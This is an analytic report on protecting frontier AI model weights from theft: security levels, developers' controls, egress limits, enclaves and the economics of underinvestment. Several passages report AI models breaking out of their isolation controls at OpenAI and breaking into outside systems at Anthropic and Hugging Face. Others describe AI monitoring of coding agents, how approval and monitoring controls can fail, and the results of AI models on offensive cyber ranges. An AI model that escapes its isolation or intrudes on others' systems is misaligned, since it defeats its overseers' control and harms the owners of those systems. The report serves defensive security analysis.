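Anthropic admitted in August that its February report had not considered the human feedback platforms as a risk surface. Roughly 50,000 people had access to models through those platforms, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic publishes more about its risks than its rivals do, yet it overlooked a path open to that many people. Its list of paths to the weights may also have gaps, although that list is much shorter and Anthropic has more reason to watch it.

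### One developer at thirty sites, five at two sites each

The dispute about cloud staff affects the comparison between few and many holders. One example is a developer that serves its model from thirty sites, ten at each of three cloud companies, compared with five developers of equal ability that each use two sites. The staff numbers here are illustrative. Each developer has 40 employees who can reach the weights. Each cloud company has 20 central administrators who can reach all the sites it runs for these developers. Each site has 15 technicians with physical access to the machines.

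| People with a possible path to some frontier weights | One developer, 30 sites, three clouds | Five developers, 10 sites, a cloud each | Five developers, 10 sites, one shared cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own staff | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Cloud administrators | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| Site technicians | 450 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 370 |
| Total without technicians | 100 | 300 | 220 |

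If technicians can get at the weights, the sole developer has the most people to worry about. If they can't, because the hardware keeps the weights encrypted or the guards are good enough, it has by far the fewest. This is because the number of technicians depends on how many sites there are, while the number of developers' staff depends on how many developers there are. With *t* technicians per site, the sole developer has 100 + 30*t* people to worry about, and the five developers with separate clouds have 300 + 10*t*. The two totals are equal at ten technicians per site. If the five share a cloud, the crossover is at six.

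The shared cloud has the lowest total of the three when technicians are included, but that total makes it look safer than it is. Each of its 20 administrators might be able to reach the models of all five developers, so a thief who bribed one administrator could steal all five companies' weights. With separate clouds, a corrupt administrator exposes only one developer. The harm to the world need not be five times as great with a shared cloud, since the models are equally capable and a thief who has one may have little use for the other four.

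The people on the list also differ in how useful they would be to a thief. An engineer who can copy the whole file with a single command is a much better recruit than a technician who would have to open a machine and get past its encryption. A sensible inventory would weight people by what they could do alone, with far less weight for anyone who needs a colleague's approval. With these numbers, a technician has to count for at least two thirds of an engineer before the sole developer comes out worse than five developers with separate clouds.

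### What fewer copies would cost

A developer that wants fewer copies can close sites, stop using a cloud company, keep its best model off some services or delete internal files. Some of these steps burden the model's users much more than others.

Closing sites makes some customers wait slightly longer. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a customer 10,000 kilometres away waits about a tenth of a second more for each round trip. That delay is too short to notice in a written conversation, but it would add 50 seconds for a software agent that makes 500 requests one after another.

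Law and capacity are more serious obstacles to keeping a model at only a few sites. A developer that left Europe would lose the customers whose data must stay there. AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists options for keeping requests in one region, keeping them within one geography, or letting Amazon send them anywhere in the world. For some models the worldwide option costs less per token than the geographic one, presumably because Amazon can use chips that would otherwise be idle while people nearby are asleep. This discount suggests that a developer with only a few sites would lose some efficiency. It doesn't measure how much would be lost by having fewer copies, since Amazon can offer it only if the model is present in all those regions.

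A developer that used fewer cloud companies might also not find enough computing capacity. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Google's agreement to supply Anthropic reportedly covers up to a million chips and more than a gigawatt of power, and it is only one of several. A popular model has to run wherever there is electricity for it. Dropping a cloud company would remove all its administrators and technicians from the inventory of people who could reach the weights, which no other measure does so cleanly. But the developer would lose its sales through that company and be more exposed if another provider's data centre opened late. Morningstar says that using several providers gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab has.

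Holding a model back reduces the number of copies only if the developer holds back the weights. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers, which restricts who can use the model without the stricter filters. But Fable 5.1 has the same weights and is on general sale, so the restriction doesn't reduce the number of places that hold them. Keeping Model 2 inside the company does reduce that number, but then customers don't get the better model at all, and few developers will accept that for long while competitors are selling theirs.

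Developers can cut internal copies with the least effect on customers. They can delete old snapshots, keep the version without safeguards at one site, and have researchers and outside testers work through an interface rather than with the files. These restrictions slow experiments, and nobody can reproduce results that depend on a deleted snapshot. Some internal copies are also the most attractive to thieves, because they include models that are better than anything on sale and models that will not refuse requests.

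## What level of security a well-funded developer can reach

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, RAND's level for stopping cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Neither had reached the two higher levels, which are meant for state attackers. People who favour a concentrated arrangement usually assume that a developer with enough money and attention can protect its weights well. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the richest AI developers, so their present security is a fair test of that assumption.

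### The assessments and Anthropic's objection

According to Faisal, the newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, also told the newspaper on the record that neither is fully at SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's account of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems.

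Anthropic's objection makes the ratings less certain, but it doesn't show that they are too low. Many of the measures on RAND's lists operate inside a company, where outsiders can't observe them. An assessor without access may overlook a control that works well, or give credit for one that exists mainly in a policy document.

Anthropic's own documents suggest about the same level. Besides the states and sophisticated insiders that its ASL-3 protections leave out, Anthropic excludes about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. The exclusion of insiders matters most for the rating, because RAND expects an SL3 system to stop an insider with real access. A company that met Anthropic's target exactly would therefore still fall slightly short of SL3. (Anthropic does have controls against such insiders. It just doesn't promise that they will work.)

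*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that no frontier developer, Anthropic included, can stop state attackers who use novel attack chains built on zero-days. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed, and an attack chain uses several flaws in turn to get further into a system. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems, so its claim about them is an informed guess. Its claim about itself is more credible because it gains nothing commercially from the admission.

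Lack of money doesn't explain the gap. Anthropic's monthly payment to SpaceX for computing capacity is larger than RAND's upper figure for the entire cost of a top-priority state operation. The two sums aren't directly comparable, since a defender has to guard every path an attacker might take, but a frontier developer with that much to spend could afford much more security if money were the only constraint. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were also gaining expertise by recruiting from the intelligence services. Such recruits know how states attack, though they may not bring classified information with them.

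### How the main controls work

Anthropic has published a list of ten controls that protect its weights. Four are meant to make stolen passwords useless. Employees log in with hardware security keys, small devices that respond only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture a usable login. Only devices that Anthropic manages can connect to systems that hold weights. Those systems block sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, and users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

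An outsider who gets past all four has to take over an approved machine while an approved employee is using it. Allowlisting makes this harder because employees' devices run only software that Anthropic has approved, so a malicious program won't start, however it got there. Allowlisting doesn't help if the attacker exploits a flaw in an approved program or tampers with an update before the supplier sends it out. Allowlisting also suits an accountant's laptop much better than a research cluster, where engineers write and run new programs all day.

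Two-person approval is aimed at insiders. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights, so a thief needs two accomplices, or one accomplice and a careless colleague. How much this helps depends on how many people can make and approve requests. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has an independent 1% chance of secretly working for a thief, and that any of them can approve any other's request.

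| People who can reach the weights | Chance that at least one is corrupt | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 6% |
| 400 | 98% | 91% |

With 40 people, the rule cuts the risk from 33% to 6% if honest colleagues check each request carefully. If they approve one bad request in ten without thinking, and a lone corrupt employee tries five times, the risk rises to about 17%. With 400 people, the rule helps very little, because the thief can probably find two accomplices. A well-funded developer can therefore undo the rule's benefit by hiring more researchers and giving them all access.

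Network segmentation divides a company's systems into zones, so that someone who breaks into one zone has to break in again to reach the next. This works only if the barriers between zones hold, and they recently failed at OpenAI, one of the richest developers. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which OpenAI's own models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Compromising a research system falls short of stealing weights, but if a model under test can get through a barrier, a state's specialists probably can too.

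Some barriers fail because somebody set them up wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three tests in which the company's models broke into real outside systems. The models had internet access because a third party's test environment was misconfigured, and Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". A developer with more money can hire more engineers to check such settings, but a larger company also has more settings and more contractors.

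Monitoring is meant to catch what other controls miss, but it is limited by human attention. Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents shows the difficulty, although it is meant to catch misbehaving models rather than thieves. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that an AI supervisor was checking at least a tenth of the code edits and commands of most employees' coding agents and raising about 10,000 alarms a week. Other AI models discarded the common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic could pay for more checking and more readers, but neither would help much if the filtering models discarded a real alarm.

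Even so, the controls can't be judged from the published list alone. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and did not say which six. There are good reasons to hide weaknesses from attackers, but the redactions also prevent customers and rivals from telling a sound control from one with a serious exception.

### What a limit on outgoing data can achieve

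Limiting outgoing data works because model weights are much larger than the text a model produces. At 100 megabits per second, an intruder with a stolen login that expires after an hour could send out 45 gigabytes, about 2% of a two-terabyte model. It is difficult to choose a limit that prevents theft without also blocking the developer's normal business.

The limit on outgoing data can't be lower than the rate at which the site sends text to its customers. Stealing the weights through that traffic takes *W* / (*f* × *n* × *b*) seconds, where *W* is the size of the weights in bytes, *f* is the share of the traffic a thief can use unnoticed, *n* is the number of tokens the site sends per second, and *b* is the number of bytes per token. For example, a busy site that sends a million tokens per second at four bytes each sends 32 megabits per second. A thief who took over the whole connection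 could remove two terabytes of weights in just under six days, but customers would notice at once. Using only 1% of the traffic to avoid detection would take about 580 days.

A thief could shorten this time. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so rounding each one to 4 bits before sending it would cut the data to a quarter and the theft to about 145 days, though the stolen model would be slightly worse. A thief inside several sites could also take a different part of the file from each. Still, months of slow leakage give a defender many chances to notice.

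Limits on outgoing data protect a few very busy sites less well than many quiet ones. If the same customers were spread over ten sites instead of one, each site's limit could be ten times lower, and a thief inside one of them would need ten times as long to copy out the weights. That partly offsets the risk from the extra administrators and technicians that ten sites need.

The method works much less well where developers build models. Researchers move snapshots of many terabytes between clusters, and for every release the company must send the full weights to each site that will serve the model. A limit low enough to stop a thief would also stop these transfers, so the company needs a separate, approved route for them, and that route becomes the obvious target. Anthropic also blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its own perimeter, which removes the easiest way around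 the limit.

### Keeping the weights where nobody can read them

The controls so far restrict who can get to the weights and how fast the file can leave. An isolated enclave is more ambitious, because it lets people use the weights without letting anyone read them. In general terms, such a system works as follows:

1. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form and keeps the key in a separate device.
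2. When a machine starts up, its hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded.
3. The key device compares this record with a list of approved software and sends the key only if they match.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside its own protected memory and runs the model there.
5. A narrow gateway lets requests in and text out, up to a fixed volume, and nobody can log in to the machine.

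If this worked perfectly, a cloud company's technician could switch off or smash a machine but not copy the model. That would remove the main drawback of a sole developer with many sites. Attackers could still target the key device, the approved software and the few people who decide which software is approved.

Hardware-based protection doesn't yet work perfectly, because it relies on the processor to secure the data inside it even from someone who has physical possession of the chip. The gaps that Thiergart and colleagues found in commercial hardware are of this kind. A developer can't close them with better procedures, and has to wait for a new generation of chips or pay a manufacturer to design one.

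Enclaves also suit finished models much better than unfinished ones. A finished model does one job, and its software changes rarely enough that someone can review every change. During training, engineers change the code constantly and need to look inside the model when something goes wrong. Researchers who study how a model reaches its answers also need to read its internal numbers. A developer could give these people approved tools, but someone would have to build and check each tool, and each would add another opening in the enclave.

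### The SL5 Standard and the time it would take

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, 2026) is an attempt to specify what it would take to stop the strongest attackers. It groups 43 controls by subject into ten families. Its target date is 2028 or 2029, but some of the work has to start long before then.

The table gives rough lead times for the main kinds of work. They are typical of such projects and do not come from the standard.

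| Kind of work | Rough lead time | Where a government may be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rules, allowlisting, fewer people with access | Weeks to months | Nowhere |
| Moving weights into isolated networks, with new research tools | One to two years | Testing by people who attack systems for a living |
| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Months to start, years to cover everyone | Background checks as deep as those for a security clearance |
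| Guarded data centres that resist eavesdropping and break-ins | Two to four years for a new building | Knowledge of how states eavesdrop, and legal power to keep people away |
| Chips that protect weights from someone who holds them | Three years or more | Possibly to persuade manufacturers |
| Suppliers free of foreign tampering | Years, and never complete | Intelligence on which suppliers a state has compromised |

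Money shortens some of these times, but not by much. A developer can pay builders to work at night, but it can't easily move a wall in a finished data centre full of running machines. Companies are making these design decisions now. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study that circulated in the Trump White House and found all the big new US data centres vulnerable to Chinese spying. If that is even roughly right, the industry is putting up buildings it will have to alter or replace before it can reach SL5. RAND warned in 2024 that sufficient security would require investments "starting today" if AI advanced quickly.

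Developers most clearly need a government's help when vetting staff and suppliers, and even the richest company can't buy that help on the open market. A company can interview an applicant and check references, but it can't search foreign intelligence reports for the applicant's name. It can inspect network equipment, but it may not know what a foreign agency would have hidden in it.

No developer has built a system that meets all 43 controls, so nobody knows whether one would hold off a top-priority state operation. The draft is more useful as a list of what a developer needs to buy and how long delivery takes. A company that hasn't ordered the items that take longest to arrive by 2027 will not have SL5 in 2029, however much it then offers to pay.

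The US standards agency NIST released its own draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026. NIST's 800 series is guidance on computer security, which private companies have to follow only if a contract or another rule requires it. A NIST document can still help a well-funded developer, because suppliers are more willing to build to a specification that many customers will ask for.

### The price in research speed

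For a rich developer, the biggest drawback of high security is probably lost time. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can reach. These measures could slow model development. An engineer on an isolated network can't install a program from the internet or consult an outside AI service, and may have to wait for a colleague's approval to look at a file.

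This worries a company in a race because the lost time accumulates. If security slows research by a share *s*, the company loses *s* months of progress each month, and a lead of *L* months over an equally fast rival lasts *L*/*s* months. A three-month lead would last two and a half years with a 10% slowdown, but only ten months with a 30% slowdown. Nobody has published a measured value of *s* for SL4 or SL5. It would also differ between teams, since people who train the model need the weights far more than people who sell it.

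The slowdown might be smaller than engineers fear. Much of it comes from the transition to working inside the enclave, and it shrinks once good tools exist for working there. AI agents now do a lot of the routine coding, and they can do it inside an isolated network. But agents need permissions, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the companies can't yet rely on agents to stay within bounds.

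The company also doesn't bear the full cost of a theft. As an invented example, suppose strong isolation would cut the yearly chance of theft by a state from 30% to 10%, but cost the developer $2 billion in lost sales. A theft would cost the developer $4 billion and everyone else $50 billion. The isolation is then worth $0.8 billion to the developer (20% of $4 billion), which is less than it costs, and $10 billion to everyone else. A profit-seeking company would therefore decline to isolate the weights, even though a government acting in everyone's interests would require it.

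Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the labs say about the risks of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity, and thinks they should be required to do more. OpenAI itself wants governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems.

One advantage of concentration is that a sole developer could move more slowly, because it would have no domestic rival to overtake it. This advantage is weaker if the developer or its government believes it is racing a foreign country, because slowing down would then seem as dangerous as it does with domestic rivals. A sole developer would also have less fear of losing customers after a theft, because they would have nowhere else to go.

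### What the companies have promised

Developers' published safety frameworks show how much of this cost they have agreed to bear. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is the most specific because it uses RAND's scale. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and similar weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. These are recommendations, and Google DeepMind doesn't promise to adopt SL4 if the rest of the field does not.

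OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework uses two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs security controls to match. The framework describes these by type, such as access management and layered defence, but does not name a class of attacker they should stop. OpenAI had not yet worked out a standard for Critical models and promised to halt further development until it had. This promise is stricter than Google DeepMind's, but it is harder for an outsider to check because there is no RAND level to compare the result with. OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

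Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed specific controls that each level of protection required. Anthropic now calls those lists "overly rigid" and has moved away from such detailed promises, but it keeps the general aim of being highly protected against most attackers. This change makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the company has met its aim and leaves that judgment to the company, although engineers do need freedom to replace outdated controls.

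None of these documents commits its company to SL5. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also allow themselves to do less if their competitors do less, as one would expect of companies that fear falling behind.

### What a larger budget buys

A larger budget helps most with costs that a developer pays once. Designing an enclave, writing secure research tools and paying for a special chip cost roughly the same whether the company uses them at two sites or thirty. Guards, inspections and shielded rooms cost more with each site. If the design work costs $500 million and each site adds $20 million, a sole developer with 30 sites pays $1.1 billion. Five developers with two sites each pay $2.7 billion in total if each does its own design work, and a smaller developer may be unable to pay its share. If the five bought a finished design from the same supplier, most of the sole developer's advantage would disappear.

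The cost of slower research, however, grows with the size of the company. A 10% slowdown costs a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research about $100 million, and one that spends $10 billion about $1 billion. Having more money therefore makes security hardware easier to afford, but it doesn't make the slowdown easier to accept. This may be why two companies with so much money are still at or below SL3.

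Other parts of security hardly depend on the budget. A company can cut the number of people who can reach its weights from 400 to 40 for very little money, if it is willing to inconvenience those who lose access. It can't buy an intelligence agency's files on its suppliers, or get a chip in 2027 if the design won't be finished until 2029. A well-funded developer that put security first could probably reach SL3 soon and might reach SL4 within a few years. Whether it could reach SL5 would depend mainly on how early it started, how much speed it gave up and how much a government was willing to help.

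## The chance that at least one of many holders is breached

In the simplest case, each of *n* holders of frontier weights has the same chance *p* of having its weights stolen within a year, independently of the others. Each holder avoids theft with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each holder has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of five holders does is 23%. Over ten years, the chance is 40% for a single holder and 92% for five. Each of the five would have to cut its yearly risk to about 1% for the group to be as safe as one holder at 5%. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often such thefts succeed.

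### Dropping the formula's assumptions

The formula assumes that the holders are equally secure, that breaches are independent, that each holder's weights are equally worth stealing, and that thieves try equally hard to breach each one. The table drops these assumptions one at a time, again with invented figures.

| Five holders | Chance of at least one theft | Chance without the change |
|---|---|---|
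| Four have a 5% risk and one has 30% | 43% | 23% |
| As above, but the weakest holder's model is too old to be worth stealing | 19% | 43% |
| All have a 5% risk, and 2 points of it come from one supplier they share | 16% | 23% |
| All have a 5% risk, and a shared supplier adds a further 2% | 24% | 23% |
| Four at 5% and one at 30%; the thief can mount one operation and picks the weakest | 30% | 43% |
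| As above, but the thief mounts five operations, all against the weakest | 83% | 43% |

One careless holder nearly doubles the total, to 43%. If that holder cut its risk from 30% to 5%, the total would fall back to 23%. If the four careful holders instead cut their own risk from 5% to 1% each, which might be very expensive, the total would still be 33%. The saying that several holders are only as secure as the weakest understates the risk, because the weakest accounts for 30% and the other four add 13 points.

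Common-mode failures, which come from a cloud company or operating system that several holders share, can raise or lower the chance that at least one holder is breached. Flaws that could cause them are plentiful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser. If part of each holder's 5% comes from a shared flaw, the holders tend to be breached in the same years, so thefts happen in fewer years but hit more holders at once. The chance that all five lose their weights in the same year is about one in three million if breaches are independent, but 2% with the shared flaw.

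This reduction occurs only if the shared supplier replaces risks that the holders would have had anyway. A small developer that moves to a well-run cloud may replace its own poor security with something better, but a developer that adds a third cloud company to the two it already uses takes on a new risk.

The last two rows depend on how many operations a thief can run. The exponent in the formula counts attempts, so a thief who makes five independent attempts on a single holder, each with a 5% chance, also succeeds 23% of the time. Against a thief with a fixed number of operations, five equally secure holders would be no worse than one. In practice, attempts on the same holder are not fully independent, because a defence that stopped the first attempt may stop the second, and the holder may learn from the first. The 83% is too high for the same reason. The top cyber powers can run enough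 standard operations to try every holder and then return to the one that looks weakest.

The calculation should include only holders that have something worth stealing. A company with poor security may also have models that are behind the frontier or already public, so using the total number of AI companies in the formula would exaggerate the risk.

### Why holders spend too little on each other's behalf

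So far this section has treated each holder's risk as fixed, but holders choose how much to spend on lowering it. Suppose that a theft from any one of five developers would cost each of them $1 billion, because competitors would get copies of a model as good as theirs. Cutting one developer's risk by a percentage point is then worth at most $50 million to the five together, but at most $10 million to that developer, which has no commercial reason to spend more. A sole developer with the whole $5 billion at stake would spend up to $50 million on the same cut, although it too would ignore the harm to the public.

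Some of economists' results on this kind of problem are less gloomy than this example. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, asked how much people will voluntarily contribute to a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add up, so each person can leave the work to others. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. If every farmer on an island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, a neglected stretch floods everyone, including the farmer who neglected it. People still contribute too little under this rule, but the shortfall tends to be considerably smaller than when contributions add up.

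The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems. In his weakest-link case, the chance that the system works depends on the lowest effort *x* that anyone makes. Each participant gains a value *v* if the system works and pays *c* per unit of effort. Nobody gains from trying harder than the least careful participant, so the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable the whole system is. (The participants could also all get stuck at a lower level, since nobody gains from being the only one to try harder, but Varian thinks the highest level that they can sustain is the likely outcome.)

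Suppose, for example, that the chance of failure is *e*⁻ˣ, where *x* is effort, so that every unit of effort reduces it by the same proportion. A participant stops adding effort when one more unit would cost as much as it is worth, which happens when the chance of failure has fallen to *c*/*v*, the cost of a unit of effort divided by the value at stake. Suppose also that five participants have the same value at stake, but *c*/*v* is 5% for four of them and 30% for the fifth, whose security is more expensive. The system settles at a 30% chance of failure, because the other four gain nothing by doing better than the fifth. If they chose the effort that was best for all five together, the chance of failure would be 10%.

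If the five were identical, they would choose the effort that is best for the group without any coordination, and Varian proves that this holds for any number of participants. Problems arise when their costs differ, because the participant that finds security most expensive sets the level for all. A larger group is more likely to include one whose costs are very high.

Varian's result for identical participants differs from the at-least-one formula, in which five identical holders are much less safe than one, because the two make different assumptions about whether holders fail together. Under the weakest-link rule, a given level of effort either protects every holder or fails at every holder, as it would if an attacker tried the same technique on all of them. The formula instead gives each holder its own chance of making a mistake. Real holders are somewhere in between, because they face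 many of the same attackers and use much of the same software, but each hires its own staff and makes its own configuration mistakes.

Varian's model is also too pessimistic about careful developers. A company loses more when its own weights are stolen than when a rival's are, so it still has a reason to protect itself when a rival is careless.

The model in *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) allows for this. It starts from airlines, which can screen their own passengers' bags but may still carry a bag that another airline failed to screen. Protection therefore removes only part of an airline's risk, and it is worth less when other airlines are unprotected. When firms are identical, the model has two stable outcomes across a wide range of costs and risks: either everyone invests in protection or nobody does.

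For example, suppose there are five AI developers, and each faces a 20% yearly chance that thieves take its weights, at a loss of $4 billion. Protection that removes this chance costs a developer $600 million a year. Each unprotected rival adds a 10% chance of the same loss, because cheap copies of an equally good model would take the developer's customers. A developer can lose the $4 billion only once.

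- If all four rivals have protection, buying it saves the developer 20% of $4 billion, or $800 million. It buys.
- If no rival has protection, there is only a 66% chance that the rivals' thefts leave the developer anything to lose. Protection is then worth 66% of $800 million, or about $525 million. It does not buy.

In the second outcome, every developer expects to lose about $1.9 billion a year, although they could all be safe for $600 million each. Not investing is still rational for each developer, since it would lose money by being the only one to invest.

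With two or three developers, protection is worth more than $600 million to each of them whatever the others do, so they all buy it. With four or more, they can get stuck in a situation where none buys it because the others haven't. The exact threshold depends on the invented figures, but the pattern agrees with Kunreuther and Heal, who found that in some situations the incentive to invest falls towards zero as the number of unprotected firms grows. Adding a holder can therefore make the existing ones less careful, which is a stronger argument for having few holders than the formula provides.

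A similar logic applies to the clauses that let developers do less when their competitors do less, which reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised. A company that writes such a clause reserves the right to stop investing if others stop. It might also be willing to invest more if it could be sure that the others would, so an enforceable minimum could move all of them to the better outcome.

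### How unequal developers are in 2026

Differences between developers matter in both the formula and the economic models, so it would be useful to know how large they are. The most systematic public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, which covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. A panel of seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

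The index gave Anthropic a B− for safety frameworks, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. Elon Musk's xAI received a D, China's Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral an F. The last four have no public framework, but the index gives them some credit for signing general commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. Mistral, for instance, signed commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit that mention robust security controls for unreleased weights, but it has not published a framework explaining how it would carry them out.

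The companies that do have frameworks make different promises about weights. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework still recommends RAND security levels, but the Future of Life Institute points out that it adopts the levels' goals and principles, not the specific measures RAND lists. Google DeepMind could therefore believe it had reached SL3 while lacking several measures RAND would require. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The measures the index lists for xAI are safety training, instructions to the model, and filters on inputs and outputs. These affect how the model behaves for its users and would not stop anyone from copying its weights.

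Public documents show how much a company discloses much better than how well it defends itself, so they don't establish that xAI leaves its weights unguarded. The Future of Life Institute states that it cannot assess what companies invest in cybersecurity to protect weights, because they rarely publish this, and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. A company that gets an F for publishing nothing could still keep its weights on a well-guarded isolated network, and a B− does not guarantee good security. Anthropic and OpenAI have the best grades for their frameworks, but outsiders have reportedly placed both at or just below SL3.

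The grades probably still carry some information. A company that has written down which attackers it wants to stop has at least had to think about them, and someone inside can complain when it falls short. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now asks signatories to set a security goal that names the attackers they should be able to stop, and to protect their weights accordingly. If the companies publish those goals, outsiders will be able to compare them, but finding out whether the companies have met them would take an inspection.

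There is also reason to doubt that the companies with the lowest grades are the most dangerous holders. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have published the weights of many of their models, so a thief can download those. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when companies were selected for the index, and stayed on the list because of its continued investment. The most dangerous holder would be one with poor security and an unpublished model close to the frontier. Public evidence is not enough to identify such a company or to rule one out.

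### Attackers who use AI

The risk from a weak holder also depends on how many attackers can exploit the weakness, and AI is increasing that number. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take human experts 20 hours.

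On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for a much harder test, Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took less than about 15 hours and cost less than about $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

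These sums are well within the $1,000 that RAND allows for an amateur's operation, but the test was easier in several ways than an attack on a frontier developer would be. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, watched for intruders or responded to them.
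- One of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The models also only had to gain control of the research systems. Someone stealing weights would then have to get terabytes of data out past any limits on outgoing traffic. But AISI gave the models no human help, and said that better tools, bigger budgets or a person steering them could improve the results.

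Other tests suggest that the strongest targets are still hard to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. AISI nevertheless considers its own results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can earn that rating by devising and carrying out a new strategy against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

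Most criminals can't switch off the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, so for now they have to use something weaker. Open-weight models are an obvious choice because anyone can remove their refusals. In a comparison that included frontier progress up to February 2026, AISI found that these models trailed the frontier in cyber ability by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It warned that this doesn't show whether they will match the frontier's more recent jumps. If they matched those jumps after a similar delay, anyone could download a model with roughly Astra's abilities in 2027.

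Attackers are already using the weaker models. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploit is new, and the NCSC thinks standard good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The attacks are also easy to detect, though this may change.

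The NCSC's findings suggest that current AI tools threaten careless holders much more than careful ones. To see the effect on the total, imagine 20 gangs that are able to attack a developer, each with a 1% chance of stealing a careless developer's weights in a year and a 0.01% chance against a careful one. If AI raises the number of capable gangs to 200, the risk rises like this:

| | 20 gangs | 200 gangs |
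|---|---|---|
| Careless developer | 18% | 87% |
| Careful developer | 0.2% | 2% |

The 87% figure is too high if the gangs all use the same model, because they will tend to try the same things and fail in the same places. Even so, ten times as many attackers could make theft from the careless developer likely while the careful one remained fairly safe. AI has the same effect on the overall chance of a breach as adding more holders, since both multiply the number of attempts.

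Defenders can use the same models, and a developer can easily afford $168 to search its own network for weaknesses, though fixing them costs more. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Software makers were by then issuing security updates at record rates, which helps every holder that installs them promptly. A holder that waits months to install them may be worse off than before, because attackers can study an update to learn which weakness it fixed.

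A theft could also make the next one easier. Someone who stole a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could remove its refusals and use it against the other developers. If a theft from the weakest of five holders doubled the yearly risk for each of the other four from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one of them lost its weights in the following year would rise from 19% to 34%.

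## What a thief gains from one stolen model

A stolen model is worth to a thief only what it adds to the models the thief can already use. In 2026 a criminal gang can download a capable model free of charge, and a large Chinese AI company can train its own, so the same weights would be worth different amounts to each. The gain has four main parts:

- how much better the stolen model is than the thief's best alternative
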